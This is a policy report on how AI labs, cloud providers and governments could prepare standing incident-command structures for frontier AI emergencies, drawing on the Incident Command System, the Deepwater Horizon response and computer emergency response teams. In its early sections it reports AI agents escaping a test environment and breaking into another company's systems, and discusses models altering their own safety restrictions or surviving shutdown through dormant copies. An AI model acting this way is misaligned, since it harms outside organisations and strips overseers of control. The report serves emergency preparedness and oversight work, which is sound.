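# Standing incident-command structures for frontier AI emergencies

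## What counts as a frontier AI emergency, and who could act in one

A frontier AI emergency is an event in which one of the most capable AI models, or a stolen copy of one, threatens serious harm, and people have to act before they fully understand what has happened. For example, someone may be copying the model out of the company that trained it, or the model may be acting on other people's computers without permission. Somebody then has to decide what to shut off, and needs both the authority and the technical means to do it. Both are split among the company that trained the model (the developer, or lab), the companies that rent out the computers it runs on (cloud providers), and governments. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the same observation and adds that a good response needs all of them to coordinate.

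Fire services and disaster agencies decide before an emergency how they will assign command and divide the work. In the United States, they use a scheme called the Incident Command System. Whether labs, cloud providers and governments need something similar for AI depends on what the emergencies would look like and what each party could do in one.

### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints let a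 developer return to an earlier version if a later one misbehaves, but each is also another copy that could be stolen.

Inference means running a trained model on a request to produce an output. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. It can create files, take actions on the web or hand work to other agents.

Loss of control has no settled definition. Bengio and colleagues use the term to mean that AI systems have come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, applies it to cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a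 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is much broader and would cover a model that pursues an unintended goal by altering its own safety restrictions. An agent that did this for one minute before an engineer shut it off would probably meet the bill's definition but clearly not that of Bengio and colleagues. For planning, a definition between these two is more useful, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. The choice matters because a definition in a plan or a law often doubles as a trigger, the observation or threshold that starts a response.

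### Three kinds of emergency

In a weight theft, an outsider or an employee copies the model's weights to machines that the developer does not control. The developer's own service may run normally throughout. After the theft, the developer cannot filter requests to the stolen copy, ban its users or withdraw it, so the response depends almost entirely on catching the transfer before it finishes. Responders may have little time to do so. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

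A different emergency arises when a model takes unauthorised actions while running on hardware where its developer can still switch it off. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer can stop the activity by ending the runs, but it is hard to notice the activity and identify whose model is responsible. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

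The worst case for a developer is a model running where the developer cannot switch it off. A thief may have started it, the model may have copied itself there, or the developer may have published the weights. Only those who own the machines, the network or the power supply might then be able to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which arrests the incident by cutting off the infrastructure the system needs, and neutralisation, which eliminates the threat. Containment has to stay in place until neutralisation is complete, because a hostile system could restart from dormant copies it may have left on other devices.

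One kind of incident can lead to another. Once a thief runs stolen weights, that copy of the model is beyond its developer's reach, and an agent that breaks into a server may find weights there to steal. Legal categories do not fit such overlaps well. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lists weight theft and loss of control as separate "critical safety incidents", but according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, both require death or bodily injury. A theft that the lab discovers on the first day, when a response could do the most good, would not meet that test.

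### What each party can do

The useful steps differ with the kind of emergency. Some of the government's entries below assume legal powers that many governments lack.

| | Weight theft | Unauthorised action, developer can still switch the model off | Model running where the developer cannot switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cut outbound connections, lock the weights, revoke credentials | End the run, revoke the agents' access and tools, return to an earlier checkpoint | Help others recognise the model and explain how it behaves |
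| Cloud provider | Preserve logs, suspend any account that is sending or receiving the copy | Suspend the account if the developer does not act, preserve logs | Suspend the accounts that run the copy |
| Government | Investigate, attribute the theft, warn other labs | Compel a developer that refuses to act, warn the organisations under attack | Compel the owners of the hardware, seek help from other states |

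The developer has by far the most ways to intervene. Gekker and colleagues list isolating the servers that answer requests, revoking customers' access, freezing fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model), rolling back to a safe checkpoint and restricting what agents may do. None of these is a single control that shuts down the whole system. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that the strongest systems run across many computers, so turning off one server may achieve little.

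Cloud providers can cut off a customer quickly, but they have a limited view of AI activity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), their billing and usage records already contain the main indicators a regulator would want. But each provider's records cover only its own business. They omit privately owned machines, and a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others. Software can tell AI training from other computing when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also questions whether dangerous use of a model would consume enough computing power to stand out.

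A compute provider could probably act against a rogue model within minutes if a lab or the police gave it the account number, but it might never find the model unaided. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes narrowing this gap with laws requiring providers to verify large customers, log their use, report suspicious activity and refuse unverified customers computing power above a set threshold.

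Governments can compel AI developers to act, though often through powers created for other purposes. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department never published the order. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) concludes that without broader safety rules, the department may have no option except one-off private directives like this one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None of the forty fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

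Investigation, attribution and warning may matter as much as compulsion. A lab whose weights have been stolen can describe how the intruder got in, but it may need an intelligence agency to identify the state behind the theft. Gekker and colleagues therefore want governments to share classified threat intelligence with labs. Warnings also have to reach the organisations under attack, since they may be the only ones able to shut the intruder out, as Hugging Face did.

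### What "standing" adds, and what it costs

Each of these parties could improvise. In a standing structure, they have decided beforehand who is on call, what triggers bring them in, which steps each person may take without asking (their decision rights) and whom to contact in other organisations. They have also rehearsed. The written part is usually a set of playbooks, each giving the sequence of actions for one type of incident.

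The main argument for this, made by the London policy institute Chatham House, is that decision-makers in a crisis have little time to react and should not be negotiating from scratch. The June order to Anthropic shows what can go wrong when they are. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody, as Fortune (2026) reported. One earlier conversation about which users Anthropic could technically cut off would probably have exposed the problem.

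Doubt about whether an incident is an emergency also slows an improvised group. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A standing rule can settle this in advance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one in which a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

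People with formal authority to act in an emergency may not use it, which is a reason to rehearse. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man was caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed.

Preparing for emergencies also places burdens on firms. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much inference compute as the activity it monitors, and reports that tighter security has considerably delayed research. Mengesha lists several less visible drawbacks. False alarms make a trigger less credible and create pressure to loosen it. Without constant upkeep, indicators decay into periodic check-ins. Fixed triggers also take discretion away from managers, who may want it when a competitor is close behind. Firms will tend to build less of this capacity than society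 needs, because all of society benefits while the burden falls on the few firms that must slow down or keep staff on standby.

A government with standing power to stop a model could stop one wrongly. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding for its June order, and Anthropic disputed the grounds. A permanent office with the same power could issue such orders more often. But officials can also overreach when they improvise. Lawfare notes that after officials grasped the security risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, some floated a licensing regime like the one for new drugs.

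Whether a standing command structure is worth maintaining depends partly on how often it would be used. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to be a normal feature of the coming years, because agents act quickly inside complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Most of those incidents would be far smaller than the emergencies discussed here, so the argument supports ordinary incident response more strongly than it supports a national command post. Gekker and colleagues consulted a little over twenty experts, who ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness but did not place them in the top ten for importance.

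### Four questions for any arrangement

Emergency arrangements differ so much in form that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions. Four will do, and they can be put equally to a fire service, a lab or a ministry:

- What triggers the response? It has to be something that people can observe early, and someone has to be watching for it.
- Who decides? The answer should name an office or a person for each step, including at night and when the chief executive is out of reach.
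- What can they stop? A lab can end its own training run and has no power over a copy on somebody else's machines.
- How fast? The clock starts when the trigger occurs and ends when the activity stops, so time spent on verification and approval counts.

The first three are close to the elements of Perez's own theory of stopping, which also covers whose knowledge counts when the evidence is disputed. That issue is part of the question of who decides, because an official who must order a shutdown will usually depend on the developer to explain what the model is doing.

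Perez's data suggest why the questions of who can decide and who can stop a system need separate answers. Two language models coded 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and classified roughly 80% as cases in which nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Few of these incidents resemble a frontier emergency, but the finding for agents suggests that a clear chain of command is little help if the person in charge has no technical means of stopping the system.

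Speed may strain the arrangement most. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and proposes that accidental ones trigger automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". With such a system, people make their decision when they set the threshold, perhaps months before the emergency.

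## The Incident Command System and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill

The Incident Command System is a standard way to organise an emergency response, with the same job titles, reporting lines and planning routine for every agency. American fire services developed it in the 1970s, and U.S. agencies now also use it for floods, chemical accidents, terrorist attacks and oil spills. The response to the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 is probably its most useful precedent for a frontier AI emergency, because the government had to direct a company that understood the failing technology far better than any official did.

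### From California wildfires to national doctrine

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the fire agencies cooperated as well as they could but had numerous problems with communication and coordination. The U.S. Forest Service reports that too many people reported to one supervisor, radios were incompatible, agencies used different words for the same things, and lines of authority were unclear. It says the worst problem was probably that objectives were unclear or missing.

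Congress funded the Forest Service in 1971 to design a better system. The next year the project, called FIRESCOPE, expanded to include the state forestry department, four city and county fire departments and the governor's emergency office (which now receives reports of AI incidents under California law). The partners did not agree on common terms and procedures until 1976. The Los Angeles Fire Department adopted the system in 1978, and the state agencies followed in 1980. By then, fire crews were starting to use it for other kinds of emergency.

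FIRESCOPE later served as the model for the National Incident Management System, according to Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security established the national system in March 2004 on President George W. Bush's orders, making incident command the common doctrine for federal, state and local responders. The fire agencies had needed about a decade after a shared disaster to develop a common system, even though they were neighbours who did the same work and fought fires together every year.

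### How the system works

Suppose a chemical warehouse catches fire. The first officer to arrive becomes the incident commander and does every job until there is too much for one person. As more crews arrive, the commander can appoint chiefs for four sections:

- Operations does the work itself, such as fighting the fire and evacuating the neighbours.
- Planning gathers information, keeps track of the people and equipment on the scene, and writes the plan for the next shift.
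- Logistics finds equipment, food, transport and radios.
- Finance and administration records costs and handles contracts and claims.

A small fire may need no section chiefs, while a large one may need hundreds of people in each section. Everyone reports to exactly one supervisor, and each supervisor oversees only a few people. *Incident Command System*, a fact sheet on wildfire management, puts this number, known as the span of control, at about five. When more people arrive, the chief splits the group and adds a supervisor.

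All agencies use the same titles and terms, so a logistics chief from one county can take over from a logistics chief from another without learning a new job. They also follow the same planning routine, which divides the response into operational periods, often of 12 or 24 hours. For each period, the commander sets objectives, the operations and planning chiefs work out how to meet them, and logistics checks that the people and equipment are available. The planning section then writes an incident action plan and the commander approves it. Supervisors brief their crews from the plan at the start of the shift, while the planners start on the next one.

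Command can pass to someone more senior, better qualified or better rested. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, and they tell everyone when the change takes effect so that there is no gap or overlap in command.

When several organisations have legal responsibility for an emergency, such as a fire that crosses from a city into a national forest, they can form a unified command. Each organisation supplies a commander, and the commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan. Each organisation keeps its own legal powers. The United States uses a related arrangement for major cyber incidents. Because unified command works by consensus, it needs a rule for what happens when the commanders cannot agree.

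The system specifies in detail who decides, but it helps much less with the other three questions. It takes effect only after somebody has raised the alarm, and it gives the commander no tools or legal powers that the participating organisations lack.

### Deepwater Horizon: who decided what

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed eleven workers. The rig had been drilling the Macondo well for BP in 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days, and government scientists later estimated the total at about 4.9 million barrels.

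The National Contingency Plan, the federal regulations for oil spills, already provided for a unified command. BP held the lease, which made it the "responsible party", so it was liable for the damage and also had a seat in the command. A Coast Guard admiral, the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, had the final say if members disagreed. On 29 April the government declared the first "Spill of National Significance", and a day later it put Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, in charge of the whole response as National Incident Commander.

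The attempts to close the well show how the division of authority worked in practice, and how it changed.

| Dates (2010) | Attempt | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April to 5 May | Closing the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the wellhead, with underwater robots | BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the valves' manufacturer, with officials observing | The valves did not seal the well |
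| 6 to 7 May | Lowering a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak | BP, after officials had approved the procedures | Icy gas crystals clogged the dome |
| 26 to 28 May | "Top kill": pumping heavy mud down the well | BP, with the coordinator's approval | Three attempts failed |
| From 3 June | Collecting oil through a loose cap | BP, under growing government pressure to collect more | Much of the oil still escaped |
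| 10 to 15 July | Fitting and closing a tight cap, the "capping stack" | Admiral Allen authorised each step after government scientists had reviewed BP's plans | The flow stopped |

On paper, the government approved nearly everything from early May. *Stopping the Spill*, a staff paper for President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, says that BP engineers in Houston drafted each operation. Officials there from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, helped identify hazards and signed the draft. A regional director of the Minerals Management Service then reviewed it again in Louisiana, and the admiral gave final approval.

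But the officials checked only whether an operation was safe and complied with regulations, not whether it was likely to work or whether BP should try something else. The regulator had at most five people in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the daily engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked two of the regulator's employees what they would do if the government took over the job, both said they would hire a major oil company.

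Poor record-keeping also hampered the earliest attempt. Transocean had altered the blowout preventer's plumbing without properly recording the change, so a control panel meant for one valve operated another. Engineers worked on the wrong valve for nearly ten days before anyone noticed. An AI lab that changes its systems every week could easily discover during an emergency that its shutdown procedure is out of date.

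### What the government knew, and from whom

BP controlled the underwater robots and all ship traffic above the well, so anyone who wanted pictures, samples or measurements needed its cooperation. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, points to a conflict of interest. BP and the public both wanted the leak stopped, but BP stood to gain from a low estimate of the flow because the law allowed penalties of $1,000 for every barrel spilled, or $3,000 in cases of gross negligence.

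The official estimate of the flow was 1,000 barrels a day on 24 April and 5,000 from 28 April to 27 May, far below the eventual estimate of 62,000 for the start of the spill. The Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011) found no evidence that anyone had intentionally underestimated the flow, but the government did make mistakes. When its scientists gave a range of 5,000 to 10,000 barrels a day, for example, the coordinator announced only that the flow could be "as much as" 5,000.

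The error in the flow estimate mattered most for the top kill. On the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior official that it would not work if more than about 13,000 barrels a day were flowing. The official replied that a new government estimate was about to appear, with a lower bound of somewhere between 12,000 and 25,000. The operation went ahead and failed. BP favored the explanation that the mud had escaped through damaged parts of the well, in which case closing the well from the top might force oil out through the sea floor. BP and the government therefore shelved the idea of a tight cap. Several government scientists later concluded that the true flow rate was the more likely reason for the failure. If they are right, the bad measurement encouraged a top kill that could not succeed, then helped delay the tight cap that eventually worked.

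BP generally gave officials the data they asked for but did not volunteer it, so officials had to know what to request. A formal process for requests was in place only by mid-June. After the top kill failed, BP's engineers met behind closed doors to work out why, until a Coast Guard admiral and the regional director of the drilling regulator walked in and said they had a right to be there. This surprised BP's staff, since officials had apparently never insisted on attending before, and the commission's staff call the intervention a turning point.

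By then the government had brought in its own scientists, under Energy Secretary Steven Chu. They had no formal role under the National Contingency Plan and needed weeks to learn enough petroleum engineering to challenge BP. One employee of the regulator worked fifteen floors below the team from the national laboratories for more than two months without ever dealing with them. BP's vice president of engineering complained that the scientists slowed the work. Some of their requests wasted effort, such as one for a pressure gauge on the loose cap that was probably clogged and reading nothing. But the scientists also pushed BP to fit the capping stack with accurate pressure sensors, which turned out to be critical.

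### The decision of 15 July

Closing the capping stack was dangerous because nobody knew whether the well below it was intact. Before shutting the well for a test, government scientists and BP agreed what each range of pressure would mean. A reading under 6,000 pounds per square inch would suggest serious damage, and BP would have to reopen the well within six hours. A reading above 7,500 would mean the well was probably sound and could stay shut for the full 48 hours of the test. A reading between the two would be ambiguous, and the test could run for 24 hours.

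The pressure reading was just over 6,600 psi. Within a few hours the science advisers agreed that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. Admiral Kevin Cook then reminded the decision-makers that they had foreseen such a reading and had agreed to keep the well shut for 24 hours if it occurred. The well stayed shut overnight while Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, built a model of the reservoir from a colleague's phone photograph of the pressure curve. The model showed that a partly emptied reservoir could explain the low pressure without any significant leak, and BP never had to reopen the well.

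This is good evidence for agreeing on triggers in advance, though it is easy to overstate. The limits gave the group a night to find out whether the well was sound, but if it had been leaking, the delay might have made things worse. The limits were also only days old and rested on weeks of work on this particular well. A lab could probably not write equally precise limits years ahead for a model it has not yet trained, but it could write them before a risky test or a deployment, while the people who understand the model are available.

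### What the reviews concluded

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in January 2011 that neither industry nor government had been prepared, and that the technology, laws and practices for containing a spill lagged behind the risks of deepwater drilling. Apart from drilling a relief well, which takes months, BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout. Its engineers devised several methods while the oil flowed, with an effectively unlimited budget. The commission's staff doubted that a smaller company could have done the same. They also judged that the government had no effective oversight structure until late May 2010.

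The Coast Guard's review is more favorable to the command system. Many of the people its team interviewed said that the system "worked as intended", and the team agreed that it had adapted well to the size of the spill. But the review rates responders' overall competence in using the system as "poor". There were too few trained people for a long campaign. The daily action plans were commonly over 100 pages long and practically unusable in the field. Until local branches received more authority, it took 24 to 48 hours to send an issue up the chain of command and get an answer. Although the review team included state officials and other federal agencies, the Coast Guard was partly reviewing its own performance, so the criticisms probably deserve more weight than the praise.

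Political leaders also changed the planned arrangements during the response. The plan assigned decisions on dispersants, the chemicals that break up oil, to a regional team of agencies, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency took over those decisions. All five Gulf governors took over the roles of their designated state coordinators. One state official, shown a plan with his signature on it, reportedly said, "I didn't sign that." A Coast Guard responder took him to mean that nobody had ever explained the plan to him. Ministers and chief executives would very likely take over decisions in a serious AI emergency too, so an exercise that only their deputies attend would leave out the likely decision-makers.

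### Directing an AI developer

A government dealing with an AI lab would start from a similar position, because the lab would have the expertise, the logs and the controls. The equivalent of the flow rate would be the extent of the incident: how many copies of the model exist, which outside systems its agents have entered, and what the model can do. The lab might be liable for the harm and would have a share price or a coming funding round to protect, so it too would have reasons to prefer a low estimate. BP warned its staff and government personnel that the pressure data were "market sensitive" and should be shared with care, and lawyers at a listed AI company would probably give a similar warning.

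In an AI emergency, the government would have one large advantage that it lacked in the oil spill. Officials could not simply order BP to turn off the well, because nobody knew how. A developer can usually end a run on its own hardware, and an official needs no special expertise to order it to do so. But officials would still depend on the developer for later questions, such as whether anything escaped before the shutdown and when the model can safely run again. If the weights have already left the developer's systems, the developer may have no more of a ready solution than BP did.

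Unified command with the developer as a member seems reasonable for a theft, where the lab is a victim and mostly wants what the government wants. It is more awkward when the lab disputes that its model did anything wrong. The commission's staff suggested closer oversight specifically on issues where the company's interests diverge from the public's, with independent scientists measuring the flow of oil. For AI, that would mean giving outside investigators direct access to logs, under terms agreed beforehand. The staff also mentioned, without having fully considered it, the idea of putting an independent person in charge of deploying the responsible company's resources. A lab would strongly resist this, but it addresses the problem that executives owe duties to shareholders even during an emergency.

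Rival companies are a second source of expertise. Two hours before the pressure test was first due, representatives of Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered, and Admiral Allen postponed the test by a day. But BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, the competitors worried about their own legal exposure, and one participant said he rarely saw non-public data. Rival AI labs would have all three problems, and trade secrets would probably limit access to data even more. Confidentiality and liability terms are among the easier things to settle in advance.

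### Does incident command work?

Researchers have studied the Incident Command System less than its wide use would suggest. Bigley and Roberts (2001) examined how a large fire department used it, and found it much more flexible than its organisation charts imply. Commanders built up the structure only as needed, moved people between roles and removed roles again. Authority over a decision could pass to whoever knew most about it, even if that person was junior. Firefighters could also improvise within limits they had learned in training. In this account, the formal structure works because experienced people know when to depart from it.

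Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) studied federal urban search-and-rescue teams in a series of disasters and concluded that incident command is only a partial solution. It works best when the responders already form a community, when the tasks are routine for them, and when few unexpected groups and activities emerge. They doubted that the government could extend it to every organisation in a disaster by decree. The Deepwater Horizon response largely fits their account. The Coast Guard and the spill contractors had practised together for years and worked together fairly well. Most of the confusion over authority involved the governors, parish presidents and Energy Department scientists, who had not practised with them.

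Later work has not overturned this. Moynihan (2009) compared several American emergencies and found that a nominal hierarchy often worked as a network, in which agencies shared authority and relied on trust they had already built. Jensen and Thompson (2016) reviewed the literature and found fairly little empirical research, along with signs that organisations often do not use the system as its designers intended. The benefit of incident command is hard to measure because nobody can run the same disaster with and without it. The case for it rests mostly on practitioners' experience and on the failures of 1970 that it was designed to prevent.

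### Incident command in software firms

Software companies, whose work is much closer to an AI lab's, have borrowed the system. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's version. An incident commander assigns the work and keeps any role not yet delegated. An operations lead fixes the problem, and only the operations team may change the affected system during the incident, because well-meaning colleagues can make an outage worse by making their own changes. Others handle communication and planning. Everyone works from a shared document that records the current state of the incident and that several people can edit at once, rather than from a printed plan for the next 12 hours. An outgoing commander explicitly tells the successor that they are now in command, and stays until the successor firmly acknowledges it.

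Google deliberately sets a low threshold for declaring an incident. The book suggests declaring one if a second team has to help, if customers can see the outage, or if the problem remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis. It also warns that these skills fade quickly without use, and recommends using the same roles for routine changes that involve several teams. A lab could use its emergency roles for ordinary outages, which would give staff far more practice than an annual drill for stolen model weights.

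But a Google outage is easier to handle because one company has authority over nearly everything involved, and engineers can often restore service by returning to an earlier version. Neither is true once someone outside the developer has a copy of an AI model's weights.

### What carries over to AI

The roles, the single line of authority and the explicit handover carry over to AI emergencies with little change. They require almost no resources and do not depend on the type of emergency. Other parts of the system rely on conditions that may not hold in an AI emergency.

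Firefighters from neighbouring counties train together and meet at real fires. The staff of one lab can do something similar, but a lab's security team, a cloud provider's abuse desk and a government duty officer may never have spoken to each other. Adding people during an emergency is a poor substitute for training together beforehand. When the White House ordered a tripling of federal personnel in the Gulf, many of the newcomers lacked training in the Incident Command System, and the Coast Guard's review found no apparent improvement in the response.

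Fires are also visible, but other emergencies may not be. Three days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the federal coordinator said that no oil appeared to be leaking, and robots found the leaks the next day. A theft of model weights may give no outward sign. A lab therefore needs good monitoring before it needs a good command post, because incident command does not detect incidents.

A wildfire has a boundary, and the Deepwater Horizon spill came from a single well under one country's jurisdiction. The response still needed several command posts, and local officials felt ignored. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, could run in a dozen countries at once. Unified command could help organisations within one country work together, but no official has authority over all the countries, so nobody would have the final say between them as the admiral did in the spill response.

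Speed is the hardest condition to meet. Planning periods of 12 or 24 hours are too slow to stop a thief who needs only minutes, so whoever is on call, or an automatic system, has to take the first steps. The slower routine is useful afterwards, when a lab may spend weeks searching for copies, tracing accounts, warning victims and deciding whether to restart. That work involves many organisations and exhausted people changing shifts, which is much closer to what the fire agencies designed the system for.

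## Computer emergency response teams, from the Morris worm to SolarWinds

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, helps the owners of computers deal with attacks and security flaws. Unlike an incident commander, it usually cannot give anyone orders. The first CERT was set up in November 1988, after a program that copied itself across the internet disabled thousands of machines and nobody had the job of organising a response. Hundreds of CERTs now exist, and the United States has since added a more formal system for serious attacks. These teams would probably hear about many AI emergencies before anyone else in government.

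### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. It broke into computers by guessing passwords and through two flaws in Unix, the most common operating system on the internet at the time. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so often that infected machines slowed almost to a halt.

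Press accounts said the worm infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the U.S. Congress's auditor, explains that somebody took an estimate that 10 percent of machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected and applied that percentage to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. Nobody made an official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for one.

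University researchers did most of the work of stopping the worm. According to the chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), programmers at Berkeley, which distributed the affected version of Unix, had a fix for the first flaw by about 4 a.m. Eastern time, seven hours after the worm began appearing at major sites. They posted a fix for the second flaw around midnight on Thursday, and by Friday evening most sites were clean. They were also lucky that a group of Unix specialists was in town for a workshop.

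Getting the fixes to other sites was harder. Many had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news about the fixes. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert and received conflicting advice, so its staff struggled to tell which fix was reliable or who had written it. The centre that monitored the military's network had not noticed the worm because its traffic looked routine. Morris, alarmed at what the worm was doing, had asked a friend at Harvard to send an anonymous warning about its methods. The friend posted it at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, but it took 26 hours to reach MIT.

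On 8 November more than 75 researchers and officials met to review what had happened. They asked for a coordination centre that would answer calls around the clock, and suggested that it might become a national command centre. A Pentagon review team wanted the centre to have access to senior decision-makers and a way to prove that a fix was genuine. In mid-November DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up something much smaller, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, with a core staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. GAO reported that the centre had "no authority" and could only make recommendations, so it would have to earn the internet community's support.

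### How a CERT works without authority

A CERT takes reports from victims, looks for patterns, publishes warnings, and puts victims in touch with the software's maker or with someone who has seen the problem before. Much of its value comes from seeing many cases at once, since a company that finds a strange file on one of its servers cannot tell on its own whether other companies have the same problem.

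CERTs also coordinate the disclosure of flaws that nobody has yet fixed, because attackers can use one vendor's published fix to find the same flaw in other vendors' systems. In October 1988, shortly before the Morris worm, Berkeley sent out a fix for a flaw in a Unix file-transfer program, but other Unix vendors had not yet released theirs. Intruders used the flaw to enter several sites in November and December, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had fixed its Berkeley machines and was still waiting for another vendor's fix.

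Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor or a CERT. The CERT checks the report, identifies other vendors with the same flaw, and agrees on a publication date with them all. The vendors prepare fixes, and everyone publishes on that date. In its early years the CERT Coordination Center generally waited until vendors were ready. Critics complained that some vendors were never ready, and some researchers began publishing flaws without warning. Since 2000 the center's normal policy has been to publish 45 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The center has no legal powers, but the deadline gives it a fair amount of leverage over vendors.

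The arrangement depends on trust, because victims report early if they expect help and confidentiality but late if they expect a fine. This is a good argument against giving a CERT the power to shut down AI systems. A lab that knew a report could end its training run would be tempted to consult its lawyers before reporting. That power may be necessary, but it probably belongs with a different office from the one that takes reports.

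Teams in different countries can also build trust more easily than they can set up a shared command. In 1990, after coordinating badly during another worm outbreak, the new teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now connects hundreds of teams around the world. A CERT therefore already knows whom to call when it needs a team in another country to contact the owner of an infected machine, although that team can refuse.

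### The American system for serious cyber incidents

By 2016 several U.S. agencies had a role in cyber incidents, and companies often did not know which one to contact. Lisa Monaco, President Obama's homeland security adviser, said they kept asking "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. Obama responded with Presidential Policy Directive 41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (The White House, 2016), which divides the federal response into three kinds of work done at the same time. The table's last column applies them to a theft of model weights.

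| Work | Lead agency | What it would cover in a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response: investigating, attributing and disrupting the attack | Justice Department, through the FBI | Finding out who took the weights and where they went |
| Asset response: helping victims protect and repair their systems | Department of Homeland Security, now through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Helping the lab remove the intruder and warning other labs |
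| Intelligence support: collecting and sharing intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Looking for signs that a foreign state holds or is running the model |

The victim runs its own recovery. If the victim is a company, the government typically stays out of decisions about the company's operations, customers and legal exposure.

For a "significant" incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The senior committees of the National Security Council can order one, and so can the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee that the White House chairs. Any two agencies that normally sit on that committee can request one. A group must form when a significant incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. Its members are normally the three lead agencies and the departments responsible for the affected industries,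 and the group may invite companies, states or foreign governments.

The name resembles unified command, but the group has much less authority. Under the directive, agencies keep their own powers, leadership and command responsibilities. The group can share information, plan and divide up tasks, but it has no equivalent of the Coast Guard admiral who had the final say in the Gulf. It refers disputes to the Cyber Response Group. When an incident affects several federal agencies, the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lets the agency that owns a system decide when to restart it, and the others give it a written recommendation. If the government cannot overrule one of its own departments on a restart, it would need some other legal basis to overrule an AI lab.

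#### The severity scale and the response plan

The government also adopted a severity scale from 0 to 5. An incident becomes significant at level 3, where it is likely to have a demonstrable impact on matters such as public safety, national security or the economy. Level 5 means an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives. Because the scale covers likely harm, officials could rate a weight theft at 3 or higher on the day the lab discovers it, when California's law would not yet apply. But they would need the lab's help to judge how much harm is likely.

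The annex gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to submit a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which it published in December 2016. The plan explains the roles and the coordinating bodies, but states that it is not a step-by-step manual. CISA issued a draft revision for public comment in December 2024, a month before the change of administration. The draft gave more space to companies and other non-federal organisations, and proposed regular updates after eight years without one.

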